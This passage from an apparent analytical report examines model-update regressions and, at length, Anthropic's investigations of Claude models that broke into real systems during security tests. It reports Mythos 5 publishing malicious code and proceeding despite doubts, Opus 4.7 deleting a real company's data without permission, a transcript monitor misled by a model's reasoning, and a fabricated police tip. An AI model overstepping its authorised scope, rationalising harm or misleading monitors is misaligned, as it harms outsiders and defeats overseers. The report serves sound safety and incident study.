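A value of 1 means that the update loses none of the old version's correct answers. Each case it does lose is a *regression*.

Suppose an AI handles 100 cases, some routine and some difficult. The old version is always right about the routine cases but right only half the time about the difficult ones. Its user has noticed this, so they accept its answers on routine cases and check the difficult ones, correcting every error. The user keeps doing this after an update.

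| | Cases | Old version right | New version right | Team right before the update | Team right after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (user accepts) | 60 | 60 | 54 | 60 | 54 |
| Difficult (user checks) | 40 | 20 | 36 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 94 |

The AI's accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent, while the team's falls from 100 to 94. Suppose the new version keeps 18 of the 20 correct answers on difficult cases. Of the 80 cases the old version got right, the new one then gets 54 + 18 = 72 right, so C is 0.9. Only six of the eight regressions, the routine ones, do harm, because the user catches the other two. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a local form of compatibility, which considers only the cases where a particular user trusts the AI. A developer can measure C on its own test data, but to measure the local form it must also know something about the user.

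On three high-stakes prediction tasks, they found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates. They proposed adding a penalty to the training objective:

L + λD

L is the usual measure of error, D measures the new version's errors on cases the old one got right, and λ sets the weight given to those errors. A larger λ preserves more of the old version's correct answers but may leave the new version less accurate overall. A developer using this method has to decide how much improvement for some users justifies the disruption to others.

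Somebody must decide which answers are right before applying the formula, so it cannot be used to determine which behavior deserves preserving. In the invoice example, if "right" means following the instructions, the old version got 9,960 of the 10,000 invoices right and the new version gets all of those right too, so C is exactly 1 and there are no regressions. If "right" means what the company wanted, the old version got 9,990 invoices right and the new one gets 9,950 of those right, so C is about 0.996 and there are 40 regressions. A developer and a customer could apply the same formula to the same invoices and disagree about whether the update made anything worse.

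### How many correct answers an update loses

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) measured regressions on a task with a fixed standard of correctness. People who build search engines increasingly use language models to grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answers a query. The study compared these grades with human ones across successive versions in six model families, without changing the prompts. It counted a regression when the old version matched the human grade exactly and the new one did not.

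The figures below are for UMBRELA, a single prompt that asks directly for a grade. Accuracy is the share of exact matches on each of two sets of test queries. The last column is an estimate.

| Update | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Regressions, share of all grades | Regressions, share of the old version's correct grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 56% and 60% | 36% and 39% | 28.0% | about 48% |
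| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 58% and 59% | 43% and 49% | 22.6% | about 38% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23% and 24% | 36% and 41% | 6.7% | about 29% |
| Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 to 3.5 | 47% and 59% | 54% and 62% | 5.7% | about 11% |
| Gemini Flash 3.7 to 3.8 | 45% and 52% | 47% and 51% | 2.3% | about 5% |

Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0 percent as a share of the correct grades given by GPT-4o Mini, but their accuracy figures rule this out. Accuracy fell from 56 to 36 percent, so at least 20 of every 56 correct grades, or about 36 percent, were lost. The published rates make sense as shares of all grades. For instance, 6.7 percent of grades regress in the move from Llama 3 to 3.1, and 21.8 percent regress in the move back. The difference of 15.1 points should equal the gain in accuracy, and it lies between the gains on the two sets of queries, 13 and 17 points.

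Read this way, the results are more troubling than they appear from the published percentages. Llama 3.1 was far more accurate than Llama 3, but it got wrong more than a quarter of the grades that Llama 3 had got right. A customer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a clear improvement. The last row shows that small updates can be much safer. When Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini Flash runs, accuracy varied by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so random variation does not explain those results.

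The prompt mattered almost as much as the model. EXAM, a more elaborate prompt, has the model answer a fixed list of questions about each passage and derives the grade from the answers. With EXAM, the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini caused regressions in 11.5 percent of grades instead of 28.0 percent, and accuracy rose. But for the update from Gemini Flash 2.5 to 3.5, EXAM raised the regression rate from 4.8 to 11.5 percent. A developer therefore cannot publish one compatibility figure that holds for every customer, because each customer's prompt helps determine which behavior is lost.

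The researchers also had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning of old and new Gemini Flash versions to find out why the grades changed. With UMBRELA, the most common reason was that the new version focused too narrowly on one keyword or detail (31 percent), and in another 14 percent it applied the criteria too rigidly. With EXAM, a third of the regressions came from an overly strict threshold, which gave slightly relevant passages a zero. This resembles the literalness that Anthropic announced, though in another company's models. The evidence is limited because a Gemini model diagnosed other Gemini versions and people checked only 50 of its nearly 12,000 diagnoses.

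### Predicting which cases will regress

Regressions would matter less if a customer could predict which cases were at risk and send those to a person or to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in five updates of small open models and in the larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3, using multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

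Some of the regressions are on easy problems. Qwen 2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. Another problem concerns a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. The teacher's weekly income is 33 × 15 × $15 = $7,425. The new version answered $2,925, the income from 13 classes, so it apparently counted one weekday instead of five.

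The simplest warning sign is low confidence, meaning that the new version assigns a low probability to its own answer. Other signs compare the two versions. *Likelihood drift*, for example, measures how much more probable the new version finds its own answer than the old version does. In symbols, with y for the new version's answer and NLL for the negative log-likelihood per word fragment (a higher value means a less probable answer), it is

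NLL_old(y) − NLL_new(y)

Sheng and Lu score each sign by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen regression above a randomly chosen case that did not regress. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect sign would score 1.

Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. Comparing the versions helped most often with programming and harder mathematics, but not for every update. Combining several signs rarely did better than the best single one. The regressions overlapped only partly with the cases that were hard for the old version. The overlap was greatest for multiple-choice questions, smaller for mathematics, and smallest for programming.

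On one large set of multiple-choice questions, confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among the questions that the old version had answered correctly, but only 0.59 to 0.63 over all the questions, which is not much better than guessing. The lower range is more realistic because customers usually do not know which old answers were correct.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of cases back to the old version. This recovers some correct answers that the new version lost, but gives up some of its improvements. The share of correct answers clearly rose in one of the three examples they describe, by 1.8 percentage points. They chose the warning sign for each example after seeing the results, so a customer choosing beforehand would probably do worse.

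The models had seven to nine billion parameters, and the sets of programming problems were small, with as few as ten regressions per update. Larger models might be more predictable. But the calculations require access to a model's internal values, which customers of many commercial models do not have. If the signs do work for such models, the developer will be in a much better position to use them than the customer.

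### What a developer could owe its users

Developers cannot have a duty to preserve every behavior of a model, because one customer may rely on a behavior that another wants corrected. Earlier Claude models, for example, sometimes skipped parts of an instruction. A company with carefully written prompts would have wanted Anthropic to fix this, but a company with a careless prompt may have been getting good results because the model skipped part of it. In the invoice example, some of the developer's other customers might have complained that the old version held invoices they had told it to approve.

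But a duty to keep only written promises seems too weak. So little of a model's behavior is promised in writing that the developer could change almost anything without breaking a promise. Anthropic told customers how Opus 4.7's behavior differed, so it treated more than its written promises as important. Calling a model a "direct upgrade" also encourages customers to expect that what worked before will still work.

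A duty to warn lies between these positions. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) told customers that the model now fitted the length of its answers to the task, called tools less often and started fewer subagents. A company that needed many subagents working in parallel would have known to ask for them explicitly. But a customer warned that a model is more literal still does not know which of its hundred prompts will fail. Such a warning could have helped the invoice company only if it already knew that its clerk depended on a loose reading.

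Developers do not always understand how their own updates change a model's behavior. In the *Best practices* post, Anthropic told users that Opus 4.7 was less wordy by default than Opus 4.6. A week later, in its report on Claude Code's quality, it described Opus 4.7 as quite verbose compared with its predecessor. Both descriptions may be true of different tasks, but a customer could not have planned around both.

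The same report describes a drop in performance that Anthropic's initial tests missed. To shorten Claude Code's answers, Anthropic limited them to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words for most final answers. It tested the limits for several weeks and found no regressions. After users complained, a broader set of tests showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits four days after releasing them. According to arknill, the public changelog recorded neither the addition nor the removal.

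It therefore seems reasonable for the duty to depend on who could have known about the reliance. If the diagnosis of the malware reminder is right, users have the strongest case, because Anthropic wrote the reminder, changed the model that read it, and hid the reminder from users, who therefore could not have reworded it. The makers of the reporting tool have a weaker case, because they wrote the prompt and Anthropic could not see that their tool would ignore anything outside "post_body". The invoice company's case is weaker than the users' for the same reason, and its developer could have compared how the two versions handled a set of invoices.

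Serious Insights compares a model update to replacing an expert in the middle of a workflow with another expert who reads instructions differently. The comparison favors the developer in one respect, since a company does not expect a replacement to have all the old expert's habits and explains the job again. But the company usually knows that it has hired somebody new, and colleagues can tell the new expert what the old one used to do. Some customers can keep using the old model while they work out what to tell the new one, though usually not forever.

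The reporting tool's team decided to use its tests as the specification. Each test has an input, a property the output must have and a way of scoring it, and the team would reject any new model that failed. This makes an unstated dependence an explicit requirement, though only the customer has agreed to it. The tests also cover only dependences that somebody has thought of. Before Sonnet 4.5, nobody on the team had written a test to check that the description contained no database command, because no model had ever put one there.

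## Could the system have noticed the mismatch? Claude's intrusions during security tests

Under the capacity condition, whether the invoice company's loss was an alignment failure depends partly on whether its new model recognized the duplicates it approved. The company can only guess, but in 2026 Anthropic was able to investigate a similar question by experiment. Several of its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. The investigators wanted to know whether the models had enough evidence to see that this was false, and whether knowing the truth would have changed what they did.

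### Seven runs that reached real systems

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret information, the "flag". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that staff found in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs. They began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Claude models already had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises.

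Staff found a fourth incident in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity, according to the fuller assessment Anthropic published in September.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name, and in the worst run copied user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
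| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran, and used one system's credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down, and broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognized a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its own target unreachable, and broke into an outside system | The model used up its processing budget |

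Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access but had not listed the systems they were allowed to attack. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do without them.

In the formula K, S ⊢ R, the requirement R was to measure the models' skills without harming outsiders. The evaluators assumed, as part of K, that everything a model could reach belonged to the exercise, but the open connection made that false. Anthropic had also given the models this assumption in writing, whereas on the 737 MAX and at Knight Capital only people held the false belief.

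### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it conceded that the distinction was not perfectly sharp. It considered the models' false belief arguably reasonable. They had no reason at first to doubt what Anthropic had told them, and such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence of a real one. A capture-the-flag exercise is also an instruction to attack something, so on this account the models did what Anthropic had asked.

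Some of the evidence Anthropic published in July already suggested that the models could notice the mismatch. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 recognized that it was inside a real company's system and continued anyway.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published on August 31, attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. By September, Anthropic plainly called the behavior misaligned.

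Anthropic still considered the configuration error the proximate cause and believed that proper isolation would have prevented every incident. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, points out that the same outside partner had built all four evaluations. But Anthropic regretted making strong claims in July "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

One of its own monitoring systems, which uses a language model to review transcripts for dangerous behavior, could make the same mistake. It flagged about 1 percent of the actions in that incident when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50 percent when researchers removed the reasoning. Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated had led the monitor to treat the actions as causing no real harm.

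### Rerunning a model with the assumption corrected

To avoid relying only on what the models said, Anthropic's researchers cut the original records shortly before a decision, changed something in the text the model would see, and let it continue from there. They did many such reruns and counted how often the model still took the harmful action. When a rerun lasted several steps, another Claude model simulated the replies of outside systems, so the experiment did not attack anything real.

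Let *a* be the harmful action, H the history up to the decision, and H′ the same history with the false assumption corrected. The result of the test is the difference

D = P(a | H) − P(a | H′)

If a model acts in 80 percent of the reruns with H and never acts with H′, D is 80 percentage points and the false assumption accounts for the behavior. If it also acts in 80 percent of the reruns with H′, D is zero, and the model would have done the same had it known the truth.

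A model that would have stopped if it had noticed the mismatch may still have misread plenty of evidence, so the researchers also had to ask what it could have noticed.

| | The truth would have stopped the model | The truth would not have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had little evidence of the truth | Honest mistake caused by the setup | The setup misled the model, but it was also willing to do harm |
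| The model had ample evidence | The model misread the evidence, through bias or lack of skill | Recklessness |

### Mythos 5 acted in spite of its doubts

Mythos 5 had ample evidence that it was acting on a real system. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the output of each action from the incident, one at a time and without the preceding history. The copies classed 79 percent of these outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the output as real for about 1 percent of its actions. For 72 percent, it treated the output as part of the simulation, and for the rest it did not address whether the system was real.

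Researchers reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing its package, with and without added hints that the internet was real. The hints raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it took actions outside its test environment about 45 percent of the time either way. In one rerun, it remarked that it was looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

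The researchers then inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. After that, the model never tried to publish the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. D was therefore close to zero for hints but large for a plain statement. Mythos 5 apparently would attack a target it thought might be real, but not one it knew was real.

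A low probability of real harm did not justify continuing. In one exchange, researchers asked the model how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5 percent. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent. Even that could be too high under the rule for stopping to ask, p · L > c. If a real attack would do 100,000 euros of damage and abandoning the exercise would waste 500 euros, the model should stop when the probability is above 0.5 percent. Researchers put similar questions to it many times. After admitting some possibility of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 percent.

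The model also seemed to continue partly because it had already started. Researchers reminded it that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped immediately in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and it stopped in 40 percent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. So a model may accept a correction and soon go back to what it was doing.

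It is less clear whether Mythos 5 internally recognized that its environment was real. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the tool found an internal signal that it was real. Anthropic considers this evidence weak, since the tool can produce false statements, and found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

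### Opus 4.7 had a different false belief

When Anthropic stopped the record at various points and asked Opus 4.7 whether its target was real, the model answered that it was 89 percent of the time. It had treated the company as a participant in the exercise because the company's site was reachable from the exercise network and the names matched. Researchers therefore tested the model's belief about whether it had permission, as well as its belief about whether the target was real.

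| What the researchers added to the record | Reruns in which the model accessed the real system | Reruns in which it changed data, tried to bypass a login or scanned the system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

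An investigator who corrected only the belief about reality would have found a D of 2 points, compared with 46 for the notice about permission, and might have concluded that Opus 4.7 didn't care about the truth. Researchers have to work out which false assumption the model was acting on before they run the test, because a wrong guess can make the model look worse than it was.

This result does not excuse Opus 4.7. It had no good evidence of permission and raised the question in only 1.5 percent of reruns. When researchers asked whether it was authorized, it said yes 75 percent of the time. When they then asked who had authorized it and whether that authorization covered a real company's system, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted, without needing any new facts. Anthropic called the attack reckless, which seems right, but Opus 4.7 was more responsive to signs about permission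 than Mythos 5 was to signs about whether its target was real.

### The research model's lucky stop

The internal research model considered more seriously whether its environment was real. After its target disappeared, it ran tests and deliberated at length, then concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. Separate copies of the model judged that 66 percent of the evidence from this period pointed to the real internet, but the original model's reasoning had put the figure at 31 percent. When researchers reran the deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion three times out of four.

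Much later, the model came across a real company's name, decided that the company was out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic took this as grounds for cautious optimism because its most recent model had stopped without prompting. The September reruns made the stop look more like luck. When restarted from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. It never stopped when researchers replaced the real name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when they wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real.

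A rate of 5.5 percent could mean very different things. If each stretch of ten actions gave the model a fresh and independent chance to stop, the probability that it would have stopped after n stretches would be

1 − (1 − 0.055)ⁿ

which is about 52 percent after 13 stretches, or 130 actions. But if a model that has ignored the evidence once tends to ignore it again, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

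Researchers also gave the research model a command for ending the exercise without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. When the model had just lost its target, it used the command within four turns in every rerun. In the original incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to abort after its target became unreachable, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run. It could still have done nothing until its budget ran out, though aborting would have been the better option. Anthropic examined this incident less closely and did not rerun it, so it isn't known whether the model would have stopped if it had known whose system it was entering.

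### The same record, given to other models

Anthropic's researchers gave the incident records to other Claude models, including the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, to see what they would do in the same position. Courts often judge negligence in a similar way, by asking what a reasonable person would have done. The approximate figures below show how often each model declined to go ahead on the next turn.

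| Record cut at a key decision | Model from the incident | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 commits to its package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model turns to neighboring systems | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 discovers the real company | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Every model in a row had the same false information and the same evidence, so the differences must come from the models. This is some of the best evidence for the alignment view, particularly in the first row, where most other Claude models also held back more often than not. The newer models did worse in the second row, where Opus 5 almost always went ahead, while the much older Opus 4.6 held back about 85 percent of the time. But these models were continuing another model's work and the researchers looked at only one turn, so the figures do not predict how the models would behave if they did the whole exercise themselves.

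### What a simulated replication can show

Anthropic also built new exercises to run from the beginning. One was set on an imitation internet, where a model had to find a flag that it could reach only by leaving the stated scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or planting malicious code, in 82 percent of 150 runs. The figure was 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1.

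These rates probably overstate the danger, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. Nobody knows how often an impossible task with unclear permission comes up in ordinary use. Anthropic trusts the broad comparison between models more than the exact rates.

A more basic difficulty in studying mismatched assumptions is that the model's belief that the setting was fake was false in the incidents but is true in the replication, which is a simulation. In every harmful run, the model had stated that the setting was at least partly fake. Mythos 5 usually called everything simulated, but in 24 percent of its harmful runs it accepted that the systems were real and claimed that the people were bots or actors. A replication can show that a model is willing to act once it has concluded that nothing is real, but it cannot show how readily the model would reach that conclusion when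 it is wrong. If the auditor's messages sound machine-written, the model may be reasonably inferring from them that the setting is fake.

The behavior also appeared outside hacking exercises. In coding tasks that a model could not complete without crossing the boundary of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across all the replications, but its chart puts the older Sonnet 4.6 at 70 percent in this replication.

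### An assumption that was true in training

The bias may come partly from training, which would make Mythos 5 a little like Ariane 5's guidance unit. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, and a model that concludes this in one of them is right. Anthropic suspects that its models may therefore lean toward the same conclusion whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behavior by saying that the setting was simulated. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a "sandbox" anyway.

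If this explanation is right, the model carried an assumption from a setting where it was true into one where it was false. Unlike Ariane 5, Mythos 5 had evidence of the change and could have acted on it. The explanation remains unproven. Anthropic did not find a definitive root cause, and the behavior became less common during Mythos 5's training.

Anthropic has firmer evidence about its decision to drop certain training tasks from Mythos 5, which it now considers a mistake. The tasks rewarded the model for accepting that a legitimate obstacle had made success impossible. Anthropic trained one version partly on these tasks and another without them, adding a penalty for unnecessary questions to the second. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. On a test of biased reasoning scored from 1 (best) to 10, the released version averaged about 4.1, while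 an experimental version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8.

In DeepMind's usage, this would be an intrinsic reason, since it lies in the model's training. But the developers also made the same kind of choice as the invoice company's supplier. They gave users a model that was less inclined to stop and ask, because users preferred it.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Nearly all the results so far come from the company that trained the models, but the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provides an independent comparison. It ran a different security challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the other two. In the worst case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push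 Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 used false identities to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

The institute had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). An accidental connection therefore cannot fully explain the model's behavior, but the model may have held a false belief about the exercise. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the testers had not told the models to avoid the internet and were unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

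Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. As XenoSpectrum reports, the two disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize when they are being tested. The simulated replications cannot settle this, since a model that recognizes the test may behave well for that reason alone.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, will investigate all four incidents that Anthropic reported. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and to let employees share confidential information with it, initially for eight weeks. METR has long wanted inquiries of this kind. According to The Decoder, it has proposed that AI companies log such incidents and have independent researchers study, or at least review, what "motives" drove the worst ones and how training and deployment produced them.

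That investigation is easy to confuse with another METR document, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's August risk report using only the report itself, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. It is not an independent check on the reruns.

### A false tip to the police

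On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a milder group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a token or fee requirement for accessing data, and evaded limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less serious than the intrusions.

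The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the incident to July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

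Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's instructions to the model, which barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A supporter of the specification view would point to that gap. A supporter of the alignment view would answer that a capable assistant should not need an instruction against inventing a witness to a killing.

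A rerun might help, but it is harder to say what to correct, because Anthropic had sent the model to real webpages and there was no false statement about a simulation. Perhaps the model took "example tasks" to mean that nothing it did would have real consequences. Researchers could test this by adding the line "Whatever you enter here goes to the police department" just before the model fills in the form. If the model then stopped, it had probably not understood what the form was for. If it still submitted an invented sighting, ignorance of the form's purpose would no longer excuse the submission.

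Adding "Do not submit forms" would probably stop the model, but that would show only that the model obeys a ban. To find out whether a model cares about the consequences, researchers have to give it a fact and let it decide what to do. In the earlier reruns with Mythos 5, the line about a live host stated a fact, while the reminder about scope was an order.

The restriction on the paid data was already evidence that the owner did not want to give free access. In the rerun, the model could be told this outright. If it still looked for a way around the restriction, it would be disregarding the owner's wishes. If it stopped, it might have mistaken the restriction for a technical fault in the original run.

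### What a rerun can decide

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such events, argues that a bad action does not by itself show misalignment. It says that researchers who have looked into alarming behavior have mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic, by contrast, started with a benign explanation and found a worse one. Reruns are useful because they can lead an investigator to either a more benign explanation or a worse one.

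Reruns produce a rate, but an investigator usually wants to know about one event. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) reports earlier work that treats the randomness in a model's decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. If a model would have stopped in 60 percent of reruns after learning the truth, we cannot say whether it would have stopped in the original run. Rates near zero or 100 percent avoid this problem, so the plain statement to Mythos 5 is more informative than many of the other edits.

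Test designers also choose how clearly to tell the model that a target is real. Outside an experiment, a computer's output won't include a line saying so, and models have to rely on hints, as people do. Mythos 5 does well when the test includes a plain statement and badly when it includes only hints, so an investigator could support either diagnosis by publishing just one of the two results. Hints seem better for judging how a model will behave in use, while a plain statement is better for finding out whether it is willing to do harm knowingly.

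The invoice company could use both versions by rerunning the new model on the 40 duplicates that the old one used to hold, first with the earlier bill beside each invoice and then with the sentence "The company has already paid for this purchase". If the model held all 40 with the sentence but none with the bills, it had failed to notice that the invoices were duplicates. If it approved them even with the sentence, it had followed the wording of its instruction over its purpose. Neither result would show that the company was right to leave duplicates out of the instruction, just as the Claude reruns do not justify the open connection.

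### Why a fixed program cannot take this test

A system can be rerun with a corrected assumption only if it can take in the correction. Ariane 5's guidance unit received measurements of the rocket's motion but had no input through which an engineer could specify that it was on a faster rocket. The simulation that reproduced the failure after the accident recreated the situation but did not correct a belief, because it was the unit's designers who had assumed that the horizontal bias would stay within range.

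MCAS received a false sensor reading and would have stayed off with the correct one, so it may look like an exception. But anyone could have predicted this from its program, without a rerun, because Boeing had fixed the response to each reading in advance. MCAS could not weigh a correct reading and decide to continue anyway. A fixed program that continues after receiving correct information has either malfunctioned or been programmed to continue.

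For a fixed program, the equivalent question is about its designers. In Ariane's case, the question is whether the partners would have protected the conversion if someone had shown them the new trajectory, and we have no way to test that now.

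## Which remedies work, and who is responsible for them

After the invoice update, the company could have kept the old model, tested the new one before using it, or checked payments for duplicates. The developer could have announced the change or trained the model to hold doubtful invoices. The dispute over names matters in practice if one name more reliably leads people to a remedy that works and to someone who can apply it.

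### Keeping the old version

Customers can fix the version they use, which engineers call *pinning*, so that a new release changes nothing until they adopt it. With pinning, 40 duplicates a month would still have been held at the invoice company, and ten would still have got through. Pinning doesn't help when a part stays the same but its setting changes. The problem with Ariane 5's guidance software was that it was in effect pinned to the Ariane 4 version, even though the rocket was different.

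Pinning also relies on a version behaving the same as long as its name stays the same. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite three faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse, although the interface customers used had not changed. One of the faults misrouted up to 16 percent of requests. In their own trial, a database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. They take this as a sign of a silent change, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so a single changed result is weak evidence of such a change.

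### What Anthropic's own tests missed

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. In an April 23 postmortem, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, the last of which was the limit on answer length.

| Change to Claude Code | In effect | What Anthropic's tests had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to shorten delays | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly less intelligence, much less waiting |
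| Older reasoning deleted from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | No fault |
| Answers limited in length | April 16 to April 20 | No regressions |

With the first change, Anthropic knew roughly what it was giving up but misjudged what users wanted. The second change contained a programming error. Claude Code should have deleted the old reasoning once, when the user returned, but it kept doing so on every later turn, and the model kept working without a record of why it had acted as it did. The error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated changes inside the company made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

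The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

Test scores vary too. The length limits eventually showed up as a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. Suppose that an old setup attempts 300 tasks, a new one attempts another 300, and each passes about 70 percent. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is then

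√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 300) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

so a real drop of three points could easily pass for chance. Anthropic does not give the size of its evaluation.

All three changes were in the harness. A company that called Opus 4.6 directly through Anthropic's API was unaffected, whereas a programmer who stayed with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code got all three. Pinning the model is therefore not enough, because its behavior also depends on the instructions and settings around it.

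Anthropic has promised broader tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions, more gradual releases, and more employees using the same build as the public. It also found that Opus 4.7 could find the programming error in a code review when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 could not. These measures should catch more faults of this kind. They are less likely to reveal a behavior that only one customer depends on, because the developer doesn't know about it.

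### Letting the customer block an update

Chishti and colleagues therefore want the customer to decide when an update goes into use. Their proposal, from April 2026, has four steps:

1. The customer writes a *production contract*, a list of required behaviors with measurable thresholds.
2. The customer groups test prompts by what could go wrong, runs each several times, and records the model version and the date.
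3. The customer compares the result for each group with its threshold.
4. If any group falls short, a *compatibility gate* blocks the update until somebody has reviewed it and, for example, changed the prompt or switched to a fallback.

For a coding assistant, the contract might require that more than 95 percent of database code pass its tests, all structured output be valid, and no code violate security rules. Separate thresholds matter because a model can do well on average and still fail on one group of cases. A threshold for held duplicates would have blocked the new invoice model, even though it followed instructions better overall.

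In a small trial, Chishti and colleagues gave 25 prompts to seven Claude models, mostly three to five times each. Authentication code stayed fairly stable across models, but structured output did not. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python. The trial shows that a customer can find such differences with little effort. The researchers ran it by hand and did not test whether a gate prevents harm in a working system.

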